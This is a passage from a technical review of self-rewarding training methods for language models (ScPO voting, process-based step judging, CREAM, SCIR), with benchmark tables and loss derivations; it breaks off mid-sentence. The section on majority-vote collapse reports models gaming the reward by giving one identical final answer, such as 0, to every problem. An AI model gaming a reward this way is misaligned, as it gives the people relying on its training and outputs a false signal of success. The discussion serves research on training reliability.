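On MT-Bench, the combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.93 for the baseline to 4.17 for M3, while the score for the other categories rose from 8.60 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues expect that the smaller gain is due to the seed prompts from Open Assistant, which contain relatively few reasoning tasks.

The difference between the gains in reasoning and in the other categories is less clear than *Self-Rewarding Language Models* suggests. Reasoning gained half as many points, but its percentage gain was slightly larger, at 6.1% compared with 5.8%. The other categories also started at 8.60 out of 10, which left little room to rise. The lack of any improvement in mathematics on AlpacaEval is better evidence that something was missing from the seed data.

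Adding reasoning prompts to the seed dataset does not seem to be enough to fix the problem. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran self-rewarding training on Open Assistant prompts mixed with questions from the training sets of five benchmarks, covering science, social situations and school mathematics, and then tested on the same benchmarks. Even with this unusually favourable choice of prompts, plain self-rewarding, with answers ranked by implicit reward, lowered Llama 2's average score from 49.35 to 40.08 over two rounds. Llama 3's average barely moved, from 80.24 to 80.71, and its mathematics score fell slightly.

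Wang and colleagues then kept the same prompts but had an external reward model rank the answers, with help from the benchmarks' correct answers. Training on these better labels raised Llama 2's average ten points from its starting score, to 59.35, whereas training on the model's own labels had lowered it by nine.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* also reports a run of the original method on mathematics questions. Over three rounds, the smaller model's average rose from 51.9 to 53.1, while the larger model's fell from 57.1 to 55.8. These later results suggest that adding reasoning prompts to the seed would not have helped much unless the judge could also distinguish good reasoning from bad, though Yuan and colleagues may still be right that Open Assistant has too few such prompts.

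### What five methods took from outside

Later methods changed the starting model and the data as well as the training procedure. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCIR, which uses Open Assistant along with LIMA, a small curated set of demonstrations, and Alpaca, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated in the style of Self-Instruct. The process-based method uses NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and PRM800K, in which people labelled individual solution steps as right or wrong.

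| Method | Starting model | Human labels used | Prompts in the loop | Help from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 70B, pretrained only | 3,200 top-ranked demonstrations; rankings behind 1,630 evaluation examples | About 20,000, written in imitation of Open Assistant | Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the prompts; Claude 2 compared checkpoints |
| Meta-Rewarding | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The original's evaluation examples | 5,000 a round for four rounds, from the original's prompts | Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the prompts; a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B wrote the example gradings |
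| Process-based | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | Step labels in PRM800K | 400, 800 and 1,200 questions from NuminaMath | OpenAI's o1 divided 28,889 solutions into steps and wrote about 4,200 example judgments; a reward model selected the steps to judge |
| SCIR | Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,030 LIMA demonstrations for Mistral-7B; preferences on 500 pairs from the second Open Assistant release | 4,000 a round for three rounds, from Alpaca | text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca, which also supplied 5,000 demonstrations for Mistral-7B |
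| CREAM | Llama 3 and Llama 2, about 7B each | About 3,400 Open Assistant demonstrations | 21,000 in all, from Open Assistant and five benchmarks | None in the main method |

In all five methods, "self" means that during the loop the model both writes the answers and decides which ones to prefer. None of the methods has the model write its own prompts.

The papers differ in how much else the model does itself. In the original, the model also produced the gradings from which it learned to judge, subject to the human filter. CREAM's model gets no grading examples and ranks answers by implicit reward. In Meta-Rewarding, the model also acts as a meta-judge, comparing its own judgments. However, it started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model already trained on human data, so the paper's claim of improvement without human supervision is true only of the later rounds.

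The process-based method least deserves the name "self-rewarding", because its model learned to judge by imitating o1, a far stronger reasoner at the time. The 92.8% accuracy measures how well it imitated o1. The model starts to contribute something of its own when it applies that skill to new questions. SCIR's model labels its own pairs, but every prompt in its loop came from a dataset generated by an OpenAI model.

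Zhou and colleagues needed example gradings for their self-rewarding baseline, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct supplied the scores. SCIR did not use those scores. The baseline did worse than SCIR even with this help from a much larger model, so the comparison favours SCIR somewhat more than it appears from the final numbers alone.

### Does improvement stay tied to the seed?

A critic could argue that self-rewarding cannot take a model far from its initial data. The loop's prompts imitate the seed, so the model trains on preference pairs for only the kinds of request that Open Assistant's contributors wrote. The judge has no special preparation for other kinds either, because it was trained on rankings of the same contributors' answers. More rounds would then refine the same abilities with diminishing returns.

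Yuan and colleagues mapped their prompts by similarity and found that the generated ones largely overlapped with the demonstrations. They call this overlap desirable, which it is if the aim is to do better on requests like those in the seed. But it also suggests that the seed limits how much the model can improve in general.

The best counter-evidence comes from Meta-Rewarding. Its training used the same imitations of Open Assistant prompts, but one of its tests was Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions selected from those that users had put to chatbots on a public website. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes the two sets of prompts as very different. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard rose from 20.6% to 29.1% after four rounds of training. Longer answers do not explain the gain, because the average length fell slightly, from 2,485 characters to 2,422.

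The four rounds of the loop added 4.9 of those 8.5 points. The other 3.6 came from fine-tuning on the evaluation examples alone, which raised the score to 24.2% before the model produced any preference pairs. Each score has a reported uncertainty of about two points either way, so the loop probably produced a real gain, though its size is uncertain. Four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, with the same length control, reached 27.3%, which suggests that the transfer to harder questions does not depend on the meta-judge.

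Training on fairly ordinary requests improved answers to hard ones, so the strongest version of the criticism is wrong. A weaker version still stands, which is that the loop may mostly have made existing abilities more reliable. Meta had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions, presumably on far more varied data than Open Assistant. Starting from a pretrained model fine-tuned only on the seed dataset would be a harder test.

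In the same experiments, improvement carried over from easier questions to harder ones, but not to the second turn of a conversation. The training prompts again had only a single turn. On MT-Bench, the first-turn score rose from 8.32 to 8.74, while the second-turn score fell by up to 0.1. With ordinary self-rewarding, the second-turn score typically fell by more than 0.2. On AlpacaEval, answers improved in 17 of 18 categories, but mathematics was again among those with only slight gains.

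### Choosing seed prompts

None of the main experiments in these five works varies only the seed prompts, so any advice has to rest on indirect evidence.

Prompts should resemble the requests that the finished model will receive. Yuan and colleagues would ideally take them from real users, and they suggest using a wider range of datasets to improve reasoning. The MT-Bench results support including longer conversations if the model will have to hold them. None of these works included such conversations, and the judge would need to grade each reply in context.

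Before adding a new kind of prompt, it is worth testing whether the starting model can judge answers to it. The test needs a few hundred such prompts with human-ranked answers or known solutions. If the model's rankings are close to chance, the new prompts will mainly produce wrong labels, and Wang and colleagues' experience with Llama 2 suggests that this can do more harm than leaving the prompts out. In that case, better grading examples or an external check on the answers should come before the new prompts.

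A small trial run will also show how many prompts yield a usable pair. If nearly every answer gets a 4, adding evaluation examples with a wider spread of scores addresses the cause more directly than writing more prompts.

There is little evidence about how many prompts these methods need. Most used between 4,000 and 15,000 per round. The process-based method used only 400 to 1,200, but it can take a pair from every step of a solution, so each prompt can yield more pairs. None of these papers showed that a larger pool would have given a better model.

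Some evaluation prompts should be unlike the seed. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same benchmarks. This is legitimate because they kept the training and test questions separate, but a gain under those conditions can't show whether the model has improved at anything else. Arena-Hard was informative about Meta-Rewarding because its questions were so different from the training prompts.

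## Scoring answers to mathematics and reasoning problems

The original rubric has no point for correctness, which matters little when the prompt asks for photography tips but more when it asks for a mathematical solution. A solution with one wrong sign can be relevant, thorough and well organized and still be useless, while a correct two-line solution may lose points for being brief. The judge, which is the same model that wrote the solution, has to check the working to catch the wrong sign.

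Prasad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models struggle to tell whether their own solutions to hard problems are correct. In a small test reported in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators 32% of the time when it scored whole mathematical solutions and 88% of the time when it compared two versions of a single step. The real difference is probably smaller, since random guessing would match a human on half of all two-way comparisons but much less often on a six-point scale. Even so, scores that match human judgment only 32% of the time are a poor basis for choosing training data.

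Prasad and colleagues score a final answer by counting how many of the model's solutions reach it, instead of having the model judge it. Process-based self-rewarding keeps the model as judge but has it compare individual reasoning steps.

### Votes in place of verdicts

Self-consistency was originally a way to get better answers from a trained model. The model solves a problem several times, with some randomness, and the user takes the most common final answer. This often works because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce many different ones. Prasad and colleagues use this vote to label training data in a method called self-consistency preference optimization (ScPO).

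Suppose a problem asks what two adults and three children pay if tickets cost £8 for adults and half that for children. The model writes 16 solutions. Nine correctly end in £28, five end in £40 because they charge everyone full price, and two end in £20 because they halve every ticket. ScPO randomly picks one of the £28 solutions as the chosen answer and one of the £20 solutions as the rejected answer. It doesn't use the £40 solutions, even though their mistake is more common.

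The pair then gets a weight equal to the difference in votes divided by the number of samples:

$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k} = \frac{9-2}{16} = \frac{7}{16} \approx 0.44.$$

Here $V$ is the number of votes for an answer, $k$ is the number of samples, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected solutions. A pair with a vote of 15 to 1 would have a weight of 0.875 and count twice as much. Plain DPO would weight both pairs equally.

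The loss for one pair, with $h$ again standing for the log-ratio between the model in training and the reference model, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}} = -\,w \log \sigma\big(\beta h(y^+) - \beta h(y^-)\big) \;-\; \frac{\alpha\, w}{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

The first term is the DPO loss multiplied by the weight. The second rewards the model for giving the chosen solution a high probability, averaged over its length $|y^+|$ in tokens. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two solutions, so a model can reduce it while both become less likely. Prasad and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.5, and use the model from the start of each round as the reference.

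At the start of a round, the log-ratios are zero, so the first term for the ticket problem is 0.44 × 0.69, or about 0.30. If the chosen solution has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, the second term adds about 0.13.

A problem produces a pair only if its most common answer gets enough votes. For the mathematics datasets, Prasad and colleagues drew eight samples and required at least half the votes in the first round, and 60% or 70% in the second. The same threshold removes many badly posed problems, because solutions to a problem with no clear answer seldom agree, so they could add new problems without knowing the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the new problems, given four examples from the training set.

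### How close voting comes to true answers

The main experiments started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, because Meta might already have tuned the instruct version on the same problems with their answers. The datasets were GSM8K and the harder MATH, which has problems from high-school competitions. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with a single answer. All the trained models went through two rounds unless marked otherwise.

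| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Preference pairs ranked by an external reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on majority solutions | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| ScPO, one round | 61.0 | 17.4 |
| ScPO, two rounds | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Preference pairs from true answers | 64.3 | 20.3 |
| ScPO combined with true answers | 66.6 | 20.5 |

Scoring answers by vote worked almost as well as scoring them against true answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, ScPO, which uses votes, did slightly better on MATH (23.2% against 22.9%) and slightly worse on GSM8K. The absolute scores are low by current standards, but the comparison between methods is still informative.

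The two runs differed in more than their labels, however. ScPO also trained on several thousand generated problems, which the run with true answers could not use because nobody had solved them. Prasad and colleagues held back about 800 problems from each dataset, with their answers, and used them to choose checkpoints and set the voting threshold. So although ScPO's training pairs were labelled without true answers, the decision of when to stop training relied on them, much as it relied on Claude 2 in the original experiments.

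On MATH, a threshold of 10% of the votes gave 6,700 pairs and a score of 15.4% after one round. A threshold of 50% gave 1,800 pairs and a score of 17.4%, while 70% gave about 700 pairs and a score of 14.8%. Removing the weight lowered scores after one round by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 points on MATH.

The vote is more informative with more samples. On GSM8K, the rank association between votes and correctness was 0.39 with two samples, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with 16. With only two samples, answers rarely get more than one vote.

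A third experiment used ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid from a list of clues. Two solutions count as the same vote only if every cell matches, so Prasad and colleagues drew 16 samples per puzzle. Two rounds of ScPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 11.6% to 18.1%, just above the 70-billion-parameter version's 17.2%. But the smaller model had trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions, and the larger model had not. Most of the gain was on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%, while accuracy on hard ones rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

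On GSM8K, the second round of training improved single answers but not the majority vote over eight answers, which scored 71.5% after the first round and 71.1% after the second. Much of the second round's benefit therefore seems to come from making single answers match the majority answer more often. The method does more than reproduce the starting model's votes, because single answers from the trained model (63.9%) beat the starting model's majority answers (51.8%). Part of that difference may come from learning to finish a solution in the expected format, which a base model often fails to do.

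### Why wrong votes can do little harm

Majority voting works surprisingly well, given that a model's most common answer contains no information the model lacks. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) propose an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They studied reinforcement learning in which an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. A training step combines many problems, and each problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore do damage mainly when many of them push the model in the same direction.

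Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority labels with the update from true answers on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the cosine between the two updates was 1 within the margin of error, so on average the updates pointed in the same direction and the effects of the wrong labels nearly cancelled out.

Randomly flipping 20% of the true labels did not change the direction of the update. Flipping the same share, but choosing the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers, cut the update's cosine with the right direction to 0.29. When about 30% were flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. So a judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, may do more harm than a judge that makes more mistakes at random.

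Training with true answers still gave better results than training with majority labels over a full run. On 500 MATH problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's single answers rose by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 with true ones. The accuracy of its majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority labels, but to 84.5% with true ones. Larger batches didn't close the gap, and Wilson and colleagues do not know exactly what causes it. They trained only this one model, for a short time, and Qwen models are known to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

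This work used reinforcement learning rather than ScPO's weighted pairs, but the same reasoning probably applies to both, since both combine labels from many problems in each update.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting cannot detect a mistake that most samples share. If nine solutions to the ticket problem had ended in the wrong answer, £40, and two in £28, ScPO would have trained the model towards £40 with the same weight of 7/16. Drawing more samples would only have made the wrong label more certain. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority reward, training on a problem converges on whichever answer was most likely at the start, right or wrong.

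With few samples, chance also plays a part. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, analysed what happens when two answers start out nearly equally likely. In their simplest case, where training adjusts the score of each answer separately and the steps are small,

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right).$$

Here $g$ is the starting gap between the two answers' scores, $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise in the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. With no gap, each answer wins half the time. With a gap of $\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$, the answer that starts behind wins about 16% of the time. In a real network, training on one answer also shifts the other answers' scores, which changes these odds.

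Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on multiple-choice questions with three models. They counted a question as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the answer did not change on any of the 1,792 settled questions.

On average, strong agreement among sampled answers is a fairly good sign of correctness, but weak agreement is not. *sGPO* (2026) compared difficulty ratings based on agreement among eight samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ratings based on true answers. Of the problems rated trivial by agreement, 92% were also trivial when rated by true answers. Of those rated hardest by agreement, the model had produced no correct solution to 70%. A high agreement threshold like ScPO's would remove many of these, but also hard problems from which the model might have learned something.

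Long training brings a worse failure, because the model can raise its reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), reward suddenly jumped and test accuracy collapsed after extended training on majority votes. The model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because every sample gave the same answer.

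Giving 0 to everything is an extreme case of the shared error that Wilson and colleagues warn about, since the wrong labels on different problems no longer cancel out. Chu and colleagues describe rewards from voting and from running code as relatively difficult to exploit. That may be true of running code, but the claim about voting fits these results badly. This matters for R-Zero, which also relies on votes.

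The collapse can be hard to see in a table of final scores. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that voting mostly scores within a few points of true answers on benchmarks, but also that voting accuracy falls sharply during training. In *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), voting peaked at 14.5% on the Minerva science and mathematics problems before it deteriorated, while a more selective variant reached 41.6%. A rising vote share does not necessarily mean that accuracy is rising. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems and found that agreement rose much faster under voting than under true answers, without a matching rise in accuracy.

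Researchers have proposed several safeguards, including one that detects when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes and another that also scores how consistently a solution's intermediate steps support its final answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that methods which only refine the vote still tie the reward to the model's own distribution of answers.

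Prasad and colleagues report no collapse in ScPO, but their main experiments ran for only two rounds. A third round added less than half a point on either mathematics dataset. The share of votes for the leading answer rose in every round, so anyone running ScPO for longer should track accuracy on problems with known answers.

### Judging one step at a time

Even when the majority answer is correct, voting can reward a bad solution. ScPO picks its chosen solution at random from those with the winning answer, and that solution may have reached the answer through two errors that cancelled out. A rejected solution may also contain five good steps and one bad one, yet training makes all six less likely.

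Process-based self-rewarding addresses this by comparing alternatives for the next step. The model has to learn this kind of judging first, and no suitable dataset existed, so the researchers built one in three stages:

1. Using the human step labels in PRM800K, they trained Qwen2.5-72B as a reward model that labels a step "+" or "−", given the problem and the earlier steps.
2. They ran a tree search over partial solutions. The search tries several possible next steps, follows the more promising ones further and returns to earlier branches when necessary. Among alternatives for the same step, they paired the one with the highest probability of "+" with the one with the lowest.
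3. After a first round of filtering, OpenAI's o1 compared the steps in each pair and explained its verdict. It saw each pair twice, in opposite orders. The researchers kept the pair only if both verdicts matched each other and the reward model's ranking.

This left 4,679 examples, of which the researchers set aside 500 for testing.

The filter makes the examples cleaner, but it also tends to remove pairs that are hard to judge. The test examples went through the same filter, so the judge's accuracy of over 90% was measured on pairs on which two other models already agreed. Its accuracy on the less clear-cut pairs that arise during self-training is unknown but probably lower.

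The loop begins after supervised training on these examples and on solutions divided into steps. The model writes six candidates for the next step, then acts as the judge and compares them with one another. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the chosen step, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected step, and the solution continues from the chosen one. If every candidate has the same score, the model discards the previous step and its chosen-rejected pair and tries again from there.

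In the ticket problem, the first step might be "Two adults pay £16." Candidates for the next step include "Three children pay £12" and "Three children pay £24." If the £12 step wins most often and the £24 step least often, they form a pair. DPO then treats the problem and the £16 step as the prompt and raises the probability of the £12 step relative to the £24 step. Because the £16 step is part of the prompt, training does not penalize it for the mistake in the £24 step.

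### Gains by iteration

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and ran the original self-rewarding method on the same models for comparison. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, an English version of China's 2023 university entrance exam, OlympiadBench, and two American competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. M1 is again the model after supervised training, and M4 has had three rounds of self-training.

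| Model and method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Change from M1 to M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 | +1.2 |
| 7B, process-based | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 | +4.4 |
| 72B, original | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 | −1.3 |
| 72B, process-based | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 | +4.7 |

The averages give equal weight to tests of very different sizes. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. For the larger model, about four fifths of the process-based gain comes from solving three more problems on AIME and five more on AMC.

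On the other four benchmarks, the larger model gained an average of 1.3 points with the process-based method and 0.2 with the original. The smaller model gained about 2.5 points with the process-based method and about 0.9 with the original. The process-based method still produces larger gains, but its advantage is smaller than the full averages suggest. The larger model also no longer declines with the original method, because that decline came from solving three fewer problems across the two competitions.

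On MATH, the larger model's solutions also went from an average of 8.4 steps at M1 to 5.5 at M4, while the average step grew by more than half. The researchers take this as a sign of better individual steps. It may also be a form of length bias, because a candidate step that contains more work could look better than the alternatives. The total length of a solution rose by only about 4%, so the model was not padding its solutions much.

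The judge is also useful after training. When the larger M4 model wrote six candidates for each step and kept the one it judged best, its average score rose from 60.6 to 62.4. ScPO has no equivalent, although a user can choose among its answers by vote.

### Cost, tasks and assumptions

ScPO is much easier to set up than the process-based method. It needs a set of problems, a way to extract the final answer and ideally a few hundred known answers for checking progress. The process-based method needs human step labels, a separate reward model, a tree search and thousands of judgments from a stronger model. Someone who already has a good step judge could skip most of this setup, but could also use that judge directly.

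In the training loop, ScPO generates eight solutions per problem, plus eight more at a higher temperature to find an answer to reject. Counting the votes takes almost no compute. With six candidates per step, the process-based method makes 15 comparisons if it compares each pair once. At 8.4 steps per problem, this means about 50 candidate steps and 126 comparisons. The process-based method can produce a preference pair at every step, whereas ScPO produces at most one per problem, so the methods differ less in compute per pair than in compute per problem.

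Voting requires correct solutions to agree more often than wrong ones, while step comparison requires the model to recognize a better step even on problems where it often fails to write one. Step comparison can in principle reject a common mistake, which voting cannot do, but not if the judge makes the same mistake. No published experiment seems to compare the two methods on the same model and problems.

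ScPO suits problems with a short, exact answer. In *Genius*, other researchers (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tried it on prompts without one, adapting the voting by clustering the model's answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 general prompts and tested it on seven reasoning benchmarks. ScPO raised the average score from 49.7 to 52.1, while the original self-rewarding method raised it to 54.4. On MATH, ScPO did better, scoring 31.0 against 30.2 for the original method and 30.5 before training. A second set of prompts gave the same pattern.

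This is a useful warning against applying ScPO to general requests, but it isn't a fair test of ScPO on mathematics, because the training prompts weren't chosen to have answers that one can count. Xu and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which beat both.

*RobustFlow* (2025) adapts ScPO to agent workflows, which are plans that chain several operations to complete a task. It compares the plans' structures for agreement and also checks how well the plans run, for example whether generated code passes its tests. Unlike voting alone, this second check provides evidence from outside the model.

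Other researchers do not appear to have run a comparable test of process-based self-rewarding. The most useful test would start from a model that had learned to judge steps without o1's verdicts, because the published results cannot separate the benefit of judging step by step from the benefit of learning to judge from a stronger model.

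## Making the self-assigned preferences more reliable

Voting works only when answers can match exactly, and two good replies to a request for gardening advice won't. For such requests the loop depends on the judge's ranking, and the pairing rule requires a ranking even when the answers barely differ in quality. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the judge's three gradings average 4.33 for one and 4 for the other. The pair enters training as a full preference, even though another set of gradings might reverse the order.

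One such pair does little damage, and random mistakes on many prompts partly cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues found for wrong votes. But the model trained on these pairs also grades the next round's answers, so a chance pattern in one round can become a bias in the next. For example, if the chosen answers happened to be slightly more formal, the updated model may favour formal answers a little, and it will then rank them higher more consistently in the next round.

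When two equally good answers differ greatly, training the model to prefer one pushes it strongly in an arbitrary direction. Training on answers with nearly the same wording barely changes the model. CREAM, SCIR and implicit preference optimization mainly address unreliable labels, while temporal self-rewarding addresses answers that have become too similar.

### Asking the previous model

If several reward models rank two answers in different orders, the answers are probably close in quality. A self-rewarding loop doesn't have several reward models, but it can compare the current model's rankings with those of the model from the previous round. In CREAM, Wang and colleagues rank each set of answers with both models and trust the labels less when the rankings differ.

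The rankings come from the implicit reward instead of written scores. The model writes five answers to a prompt, and each answer gets the score $\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ is the model before any of this training. Just after the seed stage, the score is high for answers that fine-tuning on the demonstrations has made more likely. Computing the score requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to an existing answer.

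Suppose the current model ranks five answers in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the previous model ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Five answers form ten pairs. The models disagree about A and B and about D and E, and agree on the other eight pairs. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

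$$\tau = \frac{8-2}{10} = 0.6, \qquad C = \frac{\tau+1}{2} = 0.8.$$

The consistency rate $C$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree. Wang and colleagues average it over all prompts in the round and use the average to soften the labels.

The form of the soft label comes from adding a penalty on overconfidence to DPO. Write $m$ for the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The plain DPO loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows, so the model can always reduce it by becoming surer of the label. The penalty is $-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m)$, which is smallest at $m = 0$, where the model has no preference. If the penalty has strength $\lambda$, the total is

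$$-(1+\lambda)\log \sigma(m) - \lambda \log \sigma(-m).$$

The two weights add up to $1 + 2\lambda$. Dividing by this sum does not change where the minimum lies, and gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,C_\lambda \log \sigma(m) - (1-C_\lambda)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad C_\lambda = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}.$$

This is the DPO loss for the pair as labelled, weighted by $C_\lambda$, plus the DPO loss for the reversed pair, weighted by $1 - C_\lambda$. With no penalty, $C_\lambda$ is 1 and the loss reduces to plain DPO. With $\lambda = 1/3$, $C_\lambda$ is 0.8, and it stays above one half however strong the penalty is.

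The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m) - C_\lambda$, so the loss is lowest when the model prefers the chosen answer with probability $C_\lambda$. A soft label therefore keeps training from widening the margin indefinitely. For a weight of 0.8, the minimum is at a margin of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The loss falls from 0.57 at a margin of 0.5 to 0.50 at 1.39, then rises to 0.65 at 3, where the plain DPO loss would be 0.05.

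ScPO instead multiplies the whole DPO loss by a weight, so a doubtful pair has less influence, but the loss still falls indefinitely as the model becomes more certain. When Wang and colleagues tried constant weights of this kind on Llama 3, weights of 0.25 and 0.5 gave average benchmark scores of 81.3 and 81.1 after two rounds, compared with 83.4 for CREAM.

### How well the measure fits the theory

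Wang and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as the probability that the two models disagree about a pair, rather than choosing its value themselves. They use the approximation $C_\lambda \approx 1 - \lambda$, which holds when disagreement is rare. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.2, so the approximation gives 0.8, close to the 0.86 from the exact formula.

The difference is more serious when the models disagree often. Wang and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.39 in the first round, a value that the formula for $C_\lambda$ cannot produce. Taken literally, this value gives the reversed pairs more weight than the original ones, so the model trains slightly against its own ranking. Another of their tables gives 0.73 for what appears to be the same comparison. The low figure may be an artefact of how the first round ranks answers. Because there is no earlier implicit reward, the method uses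 their raw log-probability under the starting model. The current model's score subtracts exactly that quantity, which tends to make the two rankings disagree.

Scores still rose in that round, from 80.2 to 81.7. If the weight was 0.39, measuring reliability can hardly explain the gain, and it would be worth checking how much came from training gently. From the second round on, consistency ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, and the method worked as ordinary label smoothing.

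All pairs in a round also share one weight, although the argument for CREAM is about individual pairs. When Wang and colleagues gave each prompt its own weight, the average after two rounds was 82.2 instead of 83.4. They attribute the difference to noise, which is plausible because each estimate would be based on only five answers. There may be another reason. In the ranking example, CREAM trains on the top and bottom answers, A and E, and the models agree that A is better. They disagree about pairs of neighbouring answers, which CREAM doesn't train on.

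### What CREAM gained

The longest test ran for five rounds on Llama 3. The table shows average accuracy over the five benchmarks whose training questions supplied most of the prompts. Both methods rank answers by implicit reward.

| Method | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

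CREAM helps mainly by slowing the decline. Its gains ended at M4, but by M6 it had lost less than a point, while plain self-rewarding had fallen almost 12 points below its starting score. Each round used about 9,600 prompts from a pool of 21,000, so the later rounds must have reused prompts. This reuse may have worsened the plain method's collapse.

With Llama 2, CREAM's main benefit was preventing the decline seen with plain self-rewarding. Over two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's average rose from 49.4 to 50.5 with CREAM but fell to 40.1 with plain self-rewarding. The 13-billion-parameter model's average rose from 55.4 to 57.5 with CREAM but fell to 49.3 without it. On Llama 3, CREAM also scored higher than the version with an external reward model and access to correct answers, 83.4 against 82.1. Most of that lead comes from GSM8K, where the externally rewarded model lost nearly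 five points in its last round.

Written scores did worse than implicit rewards in these experiments. When Llama 3 graded its answers with a judge prompt, its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 86.78 to 83.75 by M3. With CREAM, it rose to 89.52. Across all five benchmarks, written scores lowered the average to 77.2. Adding CREAM's consistency weighting raised this to 80.6, about where the model had started. This was a hard test for written scores because the judge apparently had no evaluation examples to learn from, and the original method had depended heavily on them.

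Agreement between successive models is also weak evidence that a label is right. The current model learned from the previous model's labels, so it will tend to share that model's mistakes. If both models favor longer responses regardless of quality, for example, they can easily agree on wrong labels. In CREAM's second round, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, but Wang and colleagues measured a ranking accuracy of no more than about 70%.

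An external reward model can check consistency more independently than the previous model can. When Wang and colleagues made this substitution, Llama 2's average after one round was 50.2 instead of 48.8, while Llama 3's barely changed. An external reward model seems to help more when the model being trained is a poor judge.

### Two opinions inside one model

A model trained with DPO can judge responses in two ways, by writing a verdict or through the reward implied by its probabilities. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods during ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B and found that they gave conflicting preferences on about half of all pairs in every round. The rate on new pairs was 49.5% in the first round and 52.5% in the third.

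Zhou and colleagues suggest that the early labels were inaccurate and that the model's judging did not improve as hoped. Their own accuracy test supports a simpler explanation, that the model was guessing. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences, the model's written verdicts were right about 50% of the time, excluding ties. A judge that guesses between two answers will disagree with any other judge on about half the pairs, however accurate the other judge is.

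The SCIR method trains the model's two judges, its implicit reward and its written judge, to agree, and runs DPO only on pairs where they do. Each training step uses two of the model's answers, picked at random from four. Let $P$ be the probability that the implicit reward favours the first answer and $Q$ the probability that the written judge does. $Q$ comes from the probability of the word that names the winner, so the judge does not have to write a justification. To reduce the influence of prompt wording and answer order, $Q$ is averaged over two judge prompts, each with the answers in both orders.

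A judge teaches the other one only if it is at least moderately sure, with a probability above 0.7 for one of the answers. Suppose $P = 0.8$ and $Q = 0.4$. The implicit reward is confident enough to teach, but the written judge, whose stronger probability is 0.6, is not. The loss on the written judge is then

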